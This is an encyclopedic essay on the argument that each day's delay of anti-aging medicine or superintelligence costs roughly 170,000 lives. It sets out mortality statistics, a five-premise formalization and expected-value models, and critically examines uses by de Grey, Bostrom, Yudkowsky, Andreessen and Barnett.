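# The daily global death toll as an argument against delaying transformative technology

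## The daily death toll and the argument built on it

The death-toll argument is a moral argument against postponing technologies that could save lives on a global scale. Roughly 150,000 to 175,000 people die worldwide each day, depending on the year and the source. People who use the argument attribute that many deaths to each day a life-saving technology is delayed. They include advocates of anti-aging research and accelerationists, who hold that AI development should speed up or at least not slow down. Critics mostly accept the number but dispute that the technology would work, that a pause in research would delay it day for day, that the people who ask for a pause are responsible for the deaths, and that nothing gained from a pause could outweigh them.

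### How many people die each day

The standard source for the daily death toll is the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024*, which contains estimates up to 2023 and projections from 2024 onward. It is still the current edition, and Our World in Data's *Death rate* (2024) lists the next update as expected in July 2027. StatisticsTimes (2025) tabulates the UN series by year, showing 62.4 million deaths in 2024, 63.1 million in 2025 and 63.6 million in 2026. That is about 171,000, 173,000 and 174,000 deaths a day, or two every second.

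In a world of about 8.2 billion people, this is a crude death rate of roughly 7.7 per 1,000 a year, or about one person in 130. The rate is "crude" because it is not adjusted for age. A country with many old people has a higher crude rate than a country with many young ones, even if the risk of death at each age is the same in both.

Older texts tend to give the daily death toll as 150,000, which was close. In the UN series, the toll was 142,000 in 1998, passed 150,000 in 2012 and reached 160,000 in 2019. The pandemic pushed it to 191,000 in 2021, and by 2023 it had dropped back to 169,000. The toll rose between 1998 and 2023 even though the death rate fell from 8.6 to 7.6 per 1,000, because the population grew faster than the rate declined. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the toll at 170,000 deaths a day, which is the current figure rounded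 down slightly.

All of these totals are estimates. Many poor countries register deaths incompletely, so statisticians fill the gaps with surveys and models, and different bodies get different answers. For 2023, the UN series gives 61.7 million deaths, and the World Health Organization gives 61 million in *The top 10 causes of death* (2026). The Global Burden of Disease study, a research project that estimates deaths by cause for every country, gives 60.0 million, with a 95% uncertainty interval of 59.0 to 61.2 million (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025, *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories*). The highest and lowest totals differ by about 4,400 deaths a day, but this is under 3% of the toll, and nobody's view of the argument depends on it.

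### Who dies, and of what

WHO's counts for the seven largest causes of death in 2023, spread evenly over the year, work out like this:

| Cause | Deaths in 2023 | Deaths per day | Share of all deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease | 9.5 million | 26,000 | 16% |
| Stroke | 6.8 million | 18,600 | 11% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.6 million | 9,900 | 6% |
| Lower respiratory infections | 2.7 million | 7,400 | 4% |
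| Alzheimer's disease and other dementias | 2.1 million | 5,800 | 3% |
| Diabetes | 2.0 million | 5,500 | 3% |
| Lung and airway cancers | 1.8 million | 4,900 | 3% |
| All causes | 61 million | 167,000 | 100% |

Six of the seven are noncommunicable diseases, chronic conditions that do not spread from person to person. Noncommunicable diseases as a whole caused 74% of all deaths in 2023, up from 58% in 2000, according to *Public health round-up* (2026), a news digest in WHO's *Bulletin*. Infections and maternal, neonatal and nutritional conditions together killed 10.3 million people, or 17% of the total, by the GBD collaborators' count. Our World in Data's *Causes of Death* puts accidents at around 4%, suicide at 1.3%, and homicide and war together at less than 1%. These tallies simplify by assigning each death a single cause, though people often have several diseases when they die.

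The leading causes of death vary greatly with a country's income. In low-income countries, seven of the top ten are communicable, still including malaria, tuberculosis and HIV. In high-income countries, nine of the top ten are noncommunicable.

Age at death also varies widely. The worldwide mean was 63.4 years in 2023, up from 46.8 in 1990. In high-income countries it was 80.9 for women and 74.8 for men. In sub-Saharan Africa, where the population is young and many small children die, it was 38.0 for women and 35.6 for men. Just under 5 million children died before the age of five in 2023, about one death in twelve. According to the United Nations, this was the first time in recent history that the number had fallen below 5 million. People aged 80 or over made up 17% of deaths in 1995, and the UN expects them to make up more than half by the late 2050s.

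### From all deaths to age-related deaths

Anti-aging medicine would not help a two-year-old with malaria, so its advocates often use a smaller number than the full toll. The version most closely tied to the argument comes from Aubrey de Grey, a gerontologist and the founder of the SENS Research Foundation, a charity that works on repairing the damage of aging. In his keynote talk *Why it is a sin NOT to strive to develop medicine*, de Grey (2013) derived it from a definition of aging as the damage that the body does to itself simply by operating, which causes disease and disability once enough of it has built up. On this definition, Alzheimer's disease is a disease of old age only because it belongs to the late stages of that lifelong process. De Grey concluded that the diseases of old age are parts of aging, and that "anything that kills older people is death from aging."

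De Grey estimated that two-thirds of deaths were age-related, or roughly 100,000 of the 150,000 to 160,000 people who died each day at the time. In industrialized countries, where hardly anyone dies of malaria, the share was about 90%. A profile published a year later, Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *British Gerontologist Tackles Age-Related Diseases Using Regenerative Medicine* (2014), gives the same figure of 100,000 and reports de Grey's explanation that young adults escape these diseases because the diseases take a long time to develop. An age-related death therefore usually means a death from a cause that rarely kills young adults. The figure of 110,000 a day, which also circulates, is two-thirds of a daily toll of 165,000. Two-thirds of the 2026 toll is about 116,000.

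Official statistics sort deaths by disease, and the nearest category is noncommunicable disease. The match is loose, because that category includes a death from cancer at thirty and excludes a death from pneumonia at ninety. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* counts more than 43 million noncommunicable deaths in 2021, about 18 million of them before the age of 70. The full 43 million is about 118,000 deaths a day, and the 25 million at age 70 or over is about 68,000. De Grey's 100,000 falls between the two, so the comparison depends heavily on the age at which "older" begins.

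### The argument in five premises

With D for the daily death toll, the argument runs as follows.

1. About D people die each day.
2. The technology would prevent a large share of these deaths.
3. Postponing the work by a day postpones the technology by a day.
4. The deaths in between count as a cost of the postponement.
5. Nothing gained by postponing outweighs that cost.

The conclusion is that nobody should postpone the work.

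Premise 3 links the work to the arrival date, when the technology begins to prevent deaths. Together, the three premises amount to a claim about counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if someone takes an action and what would have happened otherwise. If researchers stop for thirty days and this delays a cure by thirty days, the difference is the people who died during the delay whom the cure would have saved.

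Premise 4 has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, the deaths are a bad result of the delay, and anyone deciding about a delay has to weigh them. On the strong reading, the people who caused the delay are responsible for the deaths, perhaps as someone who blocks an ambulance is responsible for what happens to the patient. The argument needs only the weak reading, although much of its rhetorical force comes from the strong one.

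Nobody can be sure that the technology will work, so a careful version of the argument uses expected value: the value of each possible outcome, multiplied by its probability, with the products added up. If p is the probability that the technology works, and s is the share of deaths it would then prevent, the expected cost of one day's delay is

p × s × D lives.

If p is one half, s is two-thirds and D is 170,000, a day of delay results in about 57,000 lives lost, and a thirty-day month in 1.7 million. The slogan that every day of delay means 170,000 lives lost holds only if p and s are both 1. The formula also assumes that delay leaves p unchanged. That is a large assumption for AI, because people usually propose a delay to raise the chance that things go well.

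### The medical version and the AI version

In the medical version of the argument, the technology is a set of therapies against aging. De Grey's plan divides the damage of aging into seven types and proposes a repair for each, such as using stem cells to replace cells that the body loses and does not renew. Doctors would repeat the repairs periodically to keep the damage below the level that makes people ill. The delay in this case comes mostly from a lack of money. De Grey told the audience in 2013 that the foundation's budget had been only four million dollars the year before, and that most of the seven repairs were receiving far less funding than stem-cell therapy.

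The medical version therefore depends most on premise 2, that the therapies would work, and on premise 3, here the claim that more money today would bring them sooner. Premise 5 matters less because hardly anyone fears that research on aging could wipe out humanity. De Grey answers objections about overpopulation and long years of ill health, which would be real harms if they happened.

The AI version of the argument adds a step, since it calls for faster AI research, which would then speed up medicine. Bostrom expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, to advance biology and medicine enough to cure all diseases and restore youthful vigor to the old and the sick. The same reasoning can be applied to transformative AI, a looser term for AI able to change the economy and science as deeply as the industrial revolution did. In both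 cases the promised benefit is broader than a cure for aging. Bostrom mentions that superintelligence could also reduce deaths from infectious diseases, accidents and suicidal depression, which brings s closer to 1 and explains why writers on AI use the full figure of 170,000.

Premise 2 therefore requires more here, since AI has to become that capable and the cures have to follow. But the argument depends most on premise 5, because the technology that is supposed to end the dying might kill everyone. The catastrophe probability is the chance that launching superintelligence would do this. Bostrom accepts that it could be substantial, and compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die during surgery. Without surgery, the risk of death on any one day is small, but it adds up, and a more skillful surgeon may or may not become available in the meantime.

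To compare the two dangers, Bostrom uses the mortality hazard, which is the chance of dying per year, either for one person or averaged over a population. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a hazard of about 0.05% to 0.08%. When the hazard stays constant, remaining life expectancy is one divided by the hazard, so a person whose hazard stayed at 0.07% could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Bostrom weighs this hazard against any reduction in the probability of catastrophe that a delay would bring. The break-even risk reduction is the reduction at which a delay would be expected to save as many lives as would be lost because of it.

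Bostrom weighs the toll against the reasons for delay, and he does not conclude that every delay is wrong. For many settings of the model, the best course is to move quickly until the capability exists and then pause briefly before full deployment.

The argument also depends on whose lives are counted. Bostrom's paper takes a person-affecting view, on which the only effects that matter are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On an impersonal view, the good lives of people who might come to exist also count. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, then becomes a central concern, and a single day's deaths must be weighed against humanity's whole possible future.

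### Speeding up and not slowing down

People can use either version to demand speeding up or to object to slowing down, but the premises must establish different things in each case.

Someone who demands more speed compares the present course with one on which governments or donors do more. That person has to say how many days the extra effort would save, and doubling a research budget need not halve the wait. Premise 4 is also harder to establish in its strong sense, because the people at fault would be those who failed to fund or support something, and most of them never thought about it.

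An objection to slowing down compares the present course with a pause that somebody would have to impose. This makes it easier to believe that a year's pause would delay the technology by a year, and easier to say who caused the delay. But people who call for a pause usually do so for safety, and the objector has to show that the added safety would not outweigh the deaths. The medical version of the argument is mostly a demand for speed, while the AI version comes up most sharply when somebody proposes a pause, so the full difficulty of premise 5 applies to it.

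## Who has used the argument, and for what

By the late 1990s, people were citing the daily death toll as a reason to build superintelligence sooner. Campaigners against aging later used the argument to raise money. Since 2023, investors and entrepreneurs have used it to oppose proposals to slow AI down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once counted the toll among the main reasons to build superintelligence, now opposes anyone building it.

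### The Extropians mailing list

The Extropians were a loose group, organized around an email list, who hoped that technology would free humans from aging, death and other biological limits. Many of them looked forward to the Singularity, their name for the creation of minds smarter than human ones and the upheaval that would follow. In late 1998 Yudkowsky, then a young writer on AI, and Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, argued on the list about how hard to push for it.

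Yudkowsky argued that because nobody knew what was objectively right, people should bring about a superintelligence and leave the moral questions to it. Bostrom answered that people already know some moral truths, for example that it is wrong to torture innocents for a little fun. He added that it might matter morally that people alive today survive into the world after the Singularity, in which case it would also matter when the Singularity came and how hard anyone pushed for it. He was fairly sure that waiting would be right if a one-year delay would greatly raise everyone's chance of surviving.

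In his reply, Yudkowsky asked whether Bostrom meant that they should push faster and harder, given that 150,000 people die every day. Bostrom agreed that this was a consideration, but wanted to weigh it against the total number of sentient beings who had died or might yet live. He thought "sooner is better" was a fair rule of thumb with exceptions. He saw no reason to expect great intelligence to bring good behavior, and thought a year or two of delay might give the builders time to adjust a superintelligence's goals so that it would treat humans kindly. He takes much the same position in his 2026 timing paper, which favors a brief pause before deployment.

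Yudkowsky did not base his own case for speed on the toll either. He was in a hurry because he thought humanity would be more likely to wipe itself out the longer it had to wait. He wrote that he would always choose a better chance of success over speed, and that he did not morally care when the Singularity came, as long as it came within the next thousand years or so. He added that he would like his grandparents to live to see it.

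Just over two years later, he gave the toll a much larger role. He was now a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, Yudkowsky (2001) responded to a claim that he did not mind what became of humanity once a superintelligence existed. He replied that one of the "primary moral drivers" behind the Singularity was to stop the loss of 150,000 lives a day. He said he had held this view since the day he first heard the word "Singularity", which is hard to reconcile with what he had told Bostrom. He admitted that he had changed his mind on other points, now expecting the Singularity in 2008 instead of 2025 and accepting that making a superintelligence friendly might take additional effort.

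### The dragon

Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2002) applies the argument to aging through a story. A dragon that no weapon can hurt demands ten thousand people a day, all of them old. Over the centuries its demand grows to eighty thousand and then to a hundred thousand. Everyone adapts to this: the king builds a railway to carry the victims to the dragon's mountain, clerks track whose turn it is, and orators say that being eaten by the dragon is part of being human. Engineers eventually find a material that can pierce the dragon's scales, and they ask the king for money to build a missile. But he is busy fighting a tiger that has killed one farmer, and their petition gets lost.

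The engineers take their plan to the public, and the king has to hold an open hearing. His adviser on morality praises the fact that life is finite. A small boy says that he wants his granny back. The king agrees to pay for the missile, and it kills the dragon twelve years later. He had refused to launch it a week early and ordered more checks. The boy is now a clerk in the transport ministry, and his father dies on the last train before the launch. While the crowd cheers, the king asks why they started so late, when they could have killed the dragon five or ten years earlier.

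Bostrom then explains that the dragon represents aging, and draws eight lessons. The seventh is that a cure is urgent: it matters whether it comes in 24 years or 25, because more people than live in Canada would die in the extra year. He puts the rate at about 70 deaths a minute, which is 100,800 a day and 36.8 million a year; Canada then had about 32 million inhabitants. So Bostrom, like de Grey, was counting age-related deaths, and the number of people the dragon eats each day by the end of the story is his daily figure, rounded.

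He wanted governments to fund a massive research program to halt aging. He complained that almost the whole health budget went instead on care and on research into individual diseases, much as the king spent a seventh of his economy on feeding the dragon. In the story, the chief scientist says that the missile will take fifteen to twenty years on the budget she has asked for, and perhaps only twelve on a larger one. At a hundred thousand deaths a day, about 110 million people would die in the three years between twelve and fifteen.

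Bostrom had no such schedule for aging. He acknowledged that scientists disagreed about the means, the timescale, and whether the goal was achievable even in principle. In the story's terms, he placed the real world somewhere between the lone sage who predicts the dragon's death and the first experiment that pierces a scale. A reader can therefore accept every moral claim in the fable and still doubt that a research program would bring a cure forward even by a day.

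In the fable, the dangers of the cure are also small, and none of them could kill everyone. A stray test missile hits a hospital and kills several hundred people, and a miss on launch day would set the project back by about four years.

### De Grey's slogan

De Grey, whom Bostrom thanks for comments on drafts of the fable, has stated its lesson on urgency more briefly. In an interview quoted in Big Think's *The Future of Immortality*, he said that he would save 100,000 lives with "every day that I bring the defeat of aging forward." He called this pretty good motivation, whether or not he was one of the people saved.

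De Grey claims that bringing the technology's arrival forward by a day would save 100,000 people. He does not claim that a day of his own work would do this, or say how much work or money it would take. In a later version, quoted in Freethink's *Aubrey de Grey*, he says that each day is "30 World Trade Centers" and 110,000 people. The attack on the towers killed about 2,750 people, so 110,000 deaths would equal 40 such attacks rather than 30.

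De Grey has used the argument mainly to ask for money. In *Rejuvenation Technology*, for example, a talk to effective altruists, who try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good, he argued that aging is the world's biggest problem, that scientists understand it well enough for money to make a difference, and that the field still needs donors even though private investment has grown rapidly. He said that investors fund the parts of the problem that are easiest to solve, while a repair strategy has to cover every kind of damage. He also thought that investors judged the science badly. Unity Biotechnology, a company working on one of the seven kinds of damage, had just announced what he considered a really good result from its first clinical trial, and its share price had fallen by 20%.

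The sums were small by the standards of medical research. The SENS Research Foundation had about $5 million a year. De Grey said the early stages would cost half a billion dollars over ten years, after which investors would take over the funding. He later lowered the estimate to about a quarter of a billion. These estimates work out to roughly $25–50 million a year, five to ten times what the foundation had.

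In this talk he put less weight on deaths than his slogan suggests. He told the effective altruists that the suffering before death was more important, and that longer life was a side effect of better health. On that view, the daily death toll is a poor measure of the harm done by delay, because it leaves out the years of illness before death.

De Grey told Freethink that he spends most of his life trying to get wealthy people to write large checks. His first big study used 1,000 mice and cost $3.5 million. The next was to use 2,000 mice and cost $5 million to $6 million, far more than he had. He hopes that good results in mice will bring scientists onto popular talk shows, that the public will then demand a war on aging, and that governments will respond as they did with the COVID vaccines. Something similar happens in Bostrom's fable on the morning after the hearing, when a billion people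 realize that their turn will come before the missile is ready, and support for the project spreads beyond a few visionaries.

### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky had by then abandoned the conclusion he once drew from the toll. He described the change in two essays published in September 2008.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) traces his early outlook to science fiction and to his father, who used to say that the present system would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. He grew up suspicious of anyone who said that technology has risks as well as benefits, because many past technologies had turned out well despite people's worries. One of his examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new drugs more slowly than some other regulators. According to a source he cites, the longer process prevents 5,000 casualties a year by keeping harmful drugs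 off the market, but causes at least 20,000 to 120,000 by delaying good ones. This is the death-toll argument on a smaller scale, and Yudkowsky still thought it a sound reason to distrust caution when he wrote the essay.

In 1997 or 1998, while debating molecular nanotechnology, which would build things molecule by molecule, he noticed for the first time that a technology might end intelligent life on Earth. He decided that AI had to come before nanotechnology and that he should therefore pursue it as fast as possible, as he had already planned. The 1998 messages support this account, since he told Bostrom that the reason for haste was the danger of humanity destroying itself.

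The break came in late 2002, when, as Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997. He realized that, to the extent the designs were coherent enough to do anything, building what he intended would have killed him and everyone else. He had acknowledged such risks before and had argued carefully for taking them, but he now saw that a good argument for taking a risk does not make the risk smaller.

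He also stopped comparing himself with his rivals. AI researchers often told him that if he delayed to work on safety, less careful people would finish first, and he had once said the same. But even the most careful project could fall short of what the problem required, and then everyone would still die. He concluded that, given his earlier ignorance, only a rule against proceeding until he was certain it was safe could have saved him.

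Yudkowsky's reversal affects only the last of the argument's five premises. He did not change his mind about how many people were dying or how much their deaths mattered, but he decided that the machine he had hoped would save 150,000 people a day might kill six billion at once, as many as die in 110 years at that rate.

Even then he did not oppose superintelligence itself, and in 2008 he still intended to build one after working out how to do it safely. His position hardened later, and in 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Soares argued that the United States, China and other countries should work together to stop superintelligence.

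### "A form of murder"

The most quoted use of the argument to oppose slowing AI is in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted on the firm's website on October 16, 2023. Andreessen (2023) writes that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He calls deaths that an AI would have prevented "a form of murder" if somebody stopped that AI from existing. This is the strongest form of premise 4, because it accuses anyone who slows AI down of a crime.

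In a passage only a few lines long, Andreessen gives no figures for the daily death toll, the probability that AI would reduce it, or the time this would take. He expects people and machines together to find new cures, but his examples of deaths that AI could prevent are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. These are odd choices, given that heart disease and stroke together cause 27% of all deaths. Elsewhere in the manifesto, he addresses premise 5 by declaring that humans are, have been and always will be the masters of technology. He offers no argument for this, although people who propose a pause for safety reasons do so because they doubt it.

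Andreessen also endorses accelerationism by name and defines it as deliberately driving technological development. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) interpreted the line about murder as applying to any pause in AI development. It also reported that Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader, listened to Andreessen and would have him as a guest at his next AI forum a week later.

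Fortune (2023) accused him of attacking straw men. It asked who was proposing to slow down medical and scientific uses of AI, and why he left out the people whom AI might kill. The first question was reasonable. The best-known proposal that year, an open letter published in March, asked for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, but did not ask anyone to stop using AI to look for drugs.

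Fortune connected the manifesto with effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement whose members want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. Its best-known figure is Guillaume Verdon, who runs the company Extropic. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) is a debate between Verdon and Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In its summary, the firm mentions whether anyone can or should steer AI, the danger of concentrated power, and the value of open source, but not deaths. People can be accelerationists for reasons unrelated to medicine, and they would not have to change their minds if AI turned out to be useless against aging.

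### Matthew Barnett

Matthew Barnett has made the same case more carefully and with figures. He used to work at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and in 2025 he co-founded the AI startup Mechanize. This angered many effective altruists, a large number of whom want AI to slow down. Barnett answered that he still shared their principles but questioned the factual assumptions behind the case for slowing down.

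Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases his position on what AI could do for the billions of people alive today. Besides saving lives through faster medical progress, he expects it to bring much greater prosperity and a wider range of products. He rejects the view that possible people in the distant future outweigh these benefits, but he does not oppose every delay. He would clearly accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have saved would die in the meantime.

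"Nearly a billion" is too high. At the 2026 rate, 636 million people die in ten years, including deaths that no medicine would prevent. The correction does not change Barnett's verdict, because one percentage point of a world population of 8.2 billion is 82 million lives. Unlike Andreessen, Barnett at least gives the right kind of example, stating how long the delay would be and how much safety it would bring.

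Barnett thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delay would do little to reduce the risk. He argues that nearly every story in which AI kills everyone involves an extraordinarily capable AI, which could also do extraordinary good. Yudkowsky, for example, has described an AI that kills people with advanced nanotechnology, and Barnett replies that the same nanotechnology could cure aging. Anyone who takes the danger seriously should therefore take the medical promise seriously too, but which of the two would happen depends on whether people can control what such a system does.

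Barnett welcomed Bostrom's timing paper in the comments on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's essays appear. He predicted that readers there would dislike it because it broke a taboo by pointing out that a pause would probably do grave harm to billions of living people. He wrote that these were real people, including the readers' own parents.

Others worry less about a year's delay than about a pause that never ends. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on LessWrong on November 30, 2026 under the pseudonym wolajacy, argues that AI advances because of better chips and growing investment, that a pause would scare off investors, and that restarting would be difficult. If so, the harm from a pause would go far beyond the deaths during it, since superintelligence might never arrive. The essay's warning that "if no one builds it, everyone dies" reverses the title of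 Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

### From raising money to opposing a pause

Bostrom and de Grey cited the number of deaths to seek money for research that had very little funding. Such an argument can hold even if the research is unlikely to succeed. If the $250 million de Grey asked for had only a 1% chance of bringing the defeat of aging forward by a year, the expected gain, at 100,000 lives a day, would be 365,000 lives, for less than $700 each. If the research achieved nothing, the donors would have lost their money and whatever good it could have done elsewhere.

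The odds of a medical benefit have to be much better when someone uses the toll to oppose a pause in AI. Suppose that AI had a 1% chance of ending all deaths as soon as it arrived, and that a year's pause would delay it by a year. The pause would then lead to about 640,000 deaths in expectation, but it would save 820,000 lives if it also lowered the probability of extinction by just one hundredth of a percentage point. Someone who opposes the pause on these grounds therefore has to show both that the medical benefit is likely and that the pause would add hardly any safety. They also can't say, as de Grey could, that the field is short of money, since wolajacy worries that the enormous investment might stop.

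The people making the argument often have a stake in it, though this doesn't affect whether its premises are true. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, Barnett co-founded one, and de Grey was raising money for his own foundation.

Opponents of a pause must also explain why it could not exempt medicine. One reader of Barnett's 2026 post suggested speeding up biological tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, and slowing down the general-purpose models that cause most of the worry. Barnett replied that general-purpose agents able to do many human jobs would do far more for health, because new treatments depend on the whole economy. He pointed out that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed industries that did not yet exist, such as large plants for liquefying helium.

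He added that the usefulness of such agents is what makes them risky, and that nobody can remove the danger without making them less useful. This answers the suggestion about AlphaFold, but it also means that Barnett must defend the risk along with the medical benefit, which de Grey never had to do for stem cells. Barnett acknowledges that his case for acceleration "depends in large part on the risk being low."

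## What one day of delay changes

Delaying research today causes deaths later, among people who die shortly before the technology arrives and would have lived if it had come sooner. It does not cause today's deaths from aging, because no existing treatment could have prevented them and research could not have produced one in time.

Suppose a cure for aging is due on January 1, 2050, and a year's delay now pushes it back to January 1, 2051. The delay changes the outcome only for people who die during 2050, since those who die earlier miss the cure either way and those still alive in 2051 get it either way. Most of the people who die during 2050 are alive now. *Epidemiological and demographic trends and projections in global health* (Chang, Bolongaita and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UN expects the median age at death to reach 82 by 2050, so about half of the people who die that year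 are already 58 or older.

Someone who says that 170,000 people will die today while others hesitate is therefore counting the wrong people. The relevant toll is the one on the day the technology arrives, which may be close to 170,000 or even higher.

### The toll on the arrival date

The daily death toll will probably be much higher by the middle of the century. The crude death rate reached its lowest level ever in 2019, at 7.5 per 1,000 people, and the UN projects that it will be 9.5 in 2050, according to Chang and colleagues. The UN expects the population to be 9.7 billion by then, so about 92 million people would die each year, or 250,000 a day.

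Other forecasts are similar. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, from the Global Burden of Disease study, projects 50.8% more deaths in 2050 than in 2022 (uncertainty interval 40% to 65%). From a base of about 60 million, that is roughly 90 million a year. WHO also projected 90 million, according to UN News' *Chronic diseases taking ‘immense and increasing toll on lives’, warns WHO* (2023). This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, since WHO and the UN share much of their population data.

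The toll rises even though medicine keeps improving, because the population is aging. Chang and colleagues separated the two effects and found that falling death rates at each age will lower the total, but the growing share of old people will raise it by more. The Global Burden of Disease forecast has the same pattern. If the age structure stayed fixed, the death rate would fall by about a quarter between 2022 and 2050, but the share of people over 70 is expected to nearly double, from 6.4% to 12.2%.

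Annual deaths should keep rising for some decades after 2050. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023) explains that they should rise until they match annual births, at which point the world's population stops growing. The United Nations projects that the population will peak in the mid-2080s, at around 10.3 billion people.

More of these deaths will also be the kind that anti-aging medicine is supposed to prevent. WHO expects chronic diseases to cause 86% of the 90 million deaths. That is about 212,000 a day, more than now die each day from all causes.

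The projected rise in deaths strengthens the argument. Someone who uses today's 174,000 deaths a day for a cure that arrives in 2050 understates the toll by about 30%. The correction matters much less for people who expect superintelligence within a few years, because daily deaths in the UN series rise by only one or two thousand each year. The projections also assume that medicine improves at roughly its usual pace. Partial success against aging before 2050 would leave fewer deaths for a full cure to prevent.

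### From a late arrival to a number of deaths

No treatment reaches everyone on the same day, but a gradual rollout doesn't reduce the harm of a delay that postpones the whole rollout without changing its pace. Emanuele Ascani proved this in *A general framework for evaluating aging research* (2019), an Effective Altruism Forum essay, while writing about longevity escape velocity. This is the rate of medical progress at which new therapies arrive fast enough to stop a person's remaining life expectancy from shrinking with age.

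In Ascani's example, the therapies reach a quarter of the world in the first year, half in the second, four-fifths in the third and everyone in the fourth. Starting the whole schedule a year earlier prevents an extra quarter of a year's aging deaths in the first year, another quarter in the second, three-tenths in the third and a fifth in the fourth. These add up to one year's deaths, the same as if everyone had received the therapies at once. Ascani gives the result as 100,000, but that is the toll for one day, and the toll for a year is 36.5 million.

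The general proof is short. Let D be the daily death toll, f the share of those deaths that the technology can prevent, and a(t) the fraction of the world that it has reached by day t, which rises from 0 to 1. On day t the technology prevents f × D × a(t) deaths. If everything happens d days later, it prevents f × D × a(t − d) instead. The number of lives lost is the difference, added up over the rollout:

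f × D × ∫ [a(t) − a(t − d)] dt = f × D × d.

The integral is the area between a curve and the same curve shifted d days to the right. The two are d days apart at every height from 0 to 1, so the area is d. If the toll changes during the rollout, D becomes an average of the toll, weighted most heavily toward the days when the technology spreads fastest.

The result doesn't hold if the delay changes the shape of the curve. For example, a rollout might climb in a straight line for ten years and end when factories have made enough doses for everyone. If it starts a year late but still finishes on the original date, the area between the two lines is half a year, and the delay causes half as many deaths as it would if the whole rollout moved back a year.

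Two more quantities complete the formula. One is q, the chance that the technology works at all. The other is k, the number of days by which the arrival date moves for each day of delay now. The expected cost of a delay of d days is then

d × D × f × q × k.

This is the earlier formula, p × s × D, with q for p, f for s, and k added for premise 3. With a toll of 170,000, two-thirds of deaths preventable, a 30% chance of success and half a day lost per day of delay, one day costs

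170,000 × 2/3 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 17,000 lives,

a tenth of the headline figure. Apart from the toll, these values are only illustrative, and other choices give very different answers:

| Assumptions | D | f | q | k | Expected lives lost per day of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slogan | 170,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 170,000 |
| The example above | 170,000 | 2/3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 17,000 |
| Arrival in 2050 | 250,000 | 2/3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 25,000 |
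| Others do nearly all the same work | 170,000 | 2/3 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1,700 |
| Each lost day costs two | 170,000 | 2/3 | 0.3 | 2 | 68,000 |

The toll is the only one of these numbers that anyone has measured. Estimates of f and q can at least be based on biology and the history of medicine, but k depends on what is slowing the technology and who is delaying it.

### How much of a delay reaches the arrival date

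Some delays don't change the arrival date because something slower already determines it. If a full cure for aging needs three therapies that will be ready in ten, twelve and twenty years, a year's delay to either of the first two doesn't change the date of the full cure, but a year's delay to the third postpones it by a year. In *How to evaluate neglectedness and tractability of aging research* (2019), Ascani advises donors to focus on the hardest of the necessary problems, because these will be solved last and speeding them up moves the date most. When he wrote his first essay, therapies for worn-out stem cells and for senescent cells, which stop dividing but don't die, were already in clinical trials. Repair of the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, was still preclinical.

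Losing a year on an easy therapy can still do harm, because that therapy might save some people by itself or keep a few alive until the harder ones are ready.

In the AI version of the argument, bottlenecks make the arrival date later but do not by themselves make k smaller. Bostrom points out that many new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then need more time to reach the whole world. If AI finds a drug and the trials then take eight years, finding it a day later means finishing the trials a day later. The delay disappears only if the drug would have had to wait anyway, for example because hospitals had no room for another trial.

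A field can also catch up after a pause. If AI companies stopped their largest training runs for a year, chip factories could keep making chips and researchers could keep improving their methods, so the first runs after the pause might be much larger than the last ones before it. If this made up nine of the twelve months, k would be 0.25.

Bostrom thinks the date on which very capable AI becomes available is hard to change by much, because it depends mostly on how difficult the problem is and on investment driven by intense competition. If the leading company is three months ahead and stops for a year, the second company takes the lead after three months. The world loses three months at most, provided the second company would use the technology for medicine just as well. A pause that binds every company in every country has no such limit. By the death-toll argument's reasoning, a pause therefore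 leads to more deaths as more developers join it, and a global treaty would lead to far more than one company's decision to stop.

A day of delay can also set research back by more than a day. Scientists take other jobs, investors lose interest, and a team that broke up in a week may take a year to rebuild. *Why effective altruists ought to consider donating to hasten*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Sean Leng and Brian Kennedy, who wrote in 2019 that "positive momentum is now a big factor" in research on aging and that the field had to keep it up. They did not measure how much harm a loss of momentum would do. Even a small chance of a very long stoppage greatly increases the expected delay. If a one-year pause in AI had a 10% chance of turning into a fifty-year one, the expected delay would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 years. The formula can account for wolajacy's worry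 about a pause that never ends in this way.

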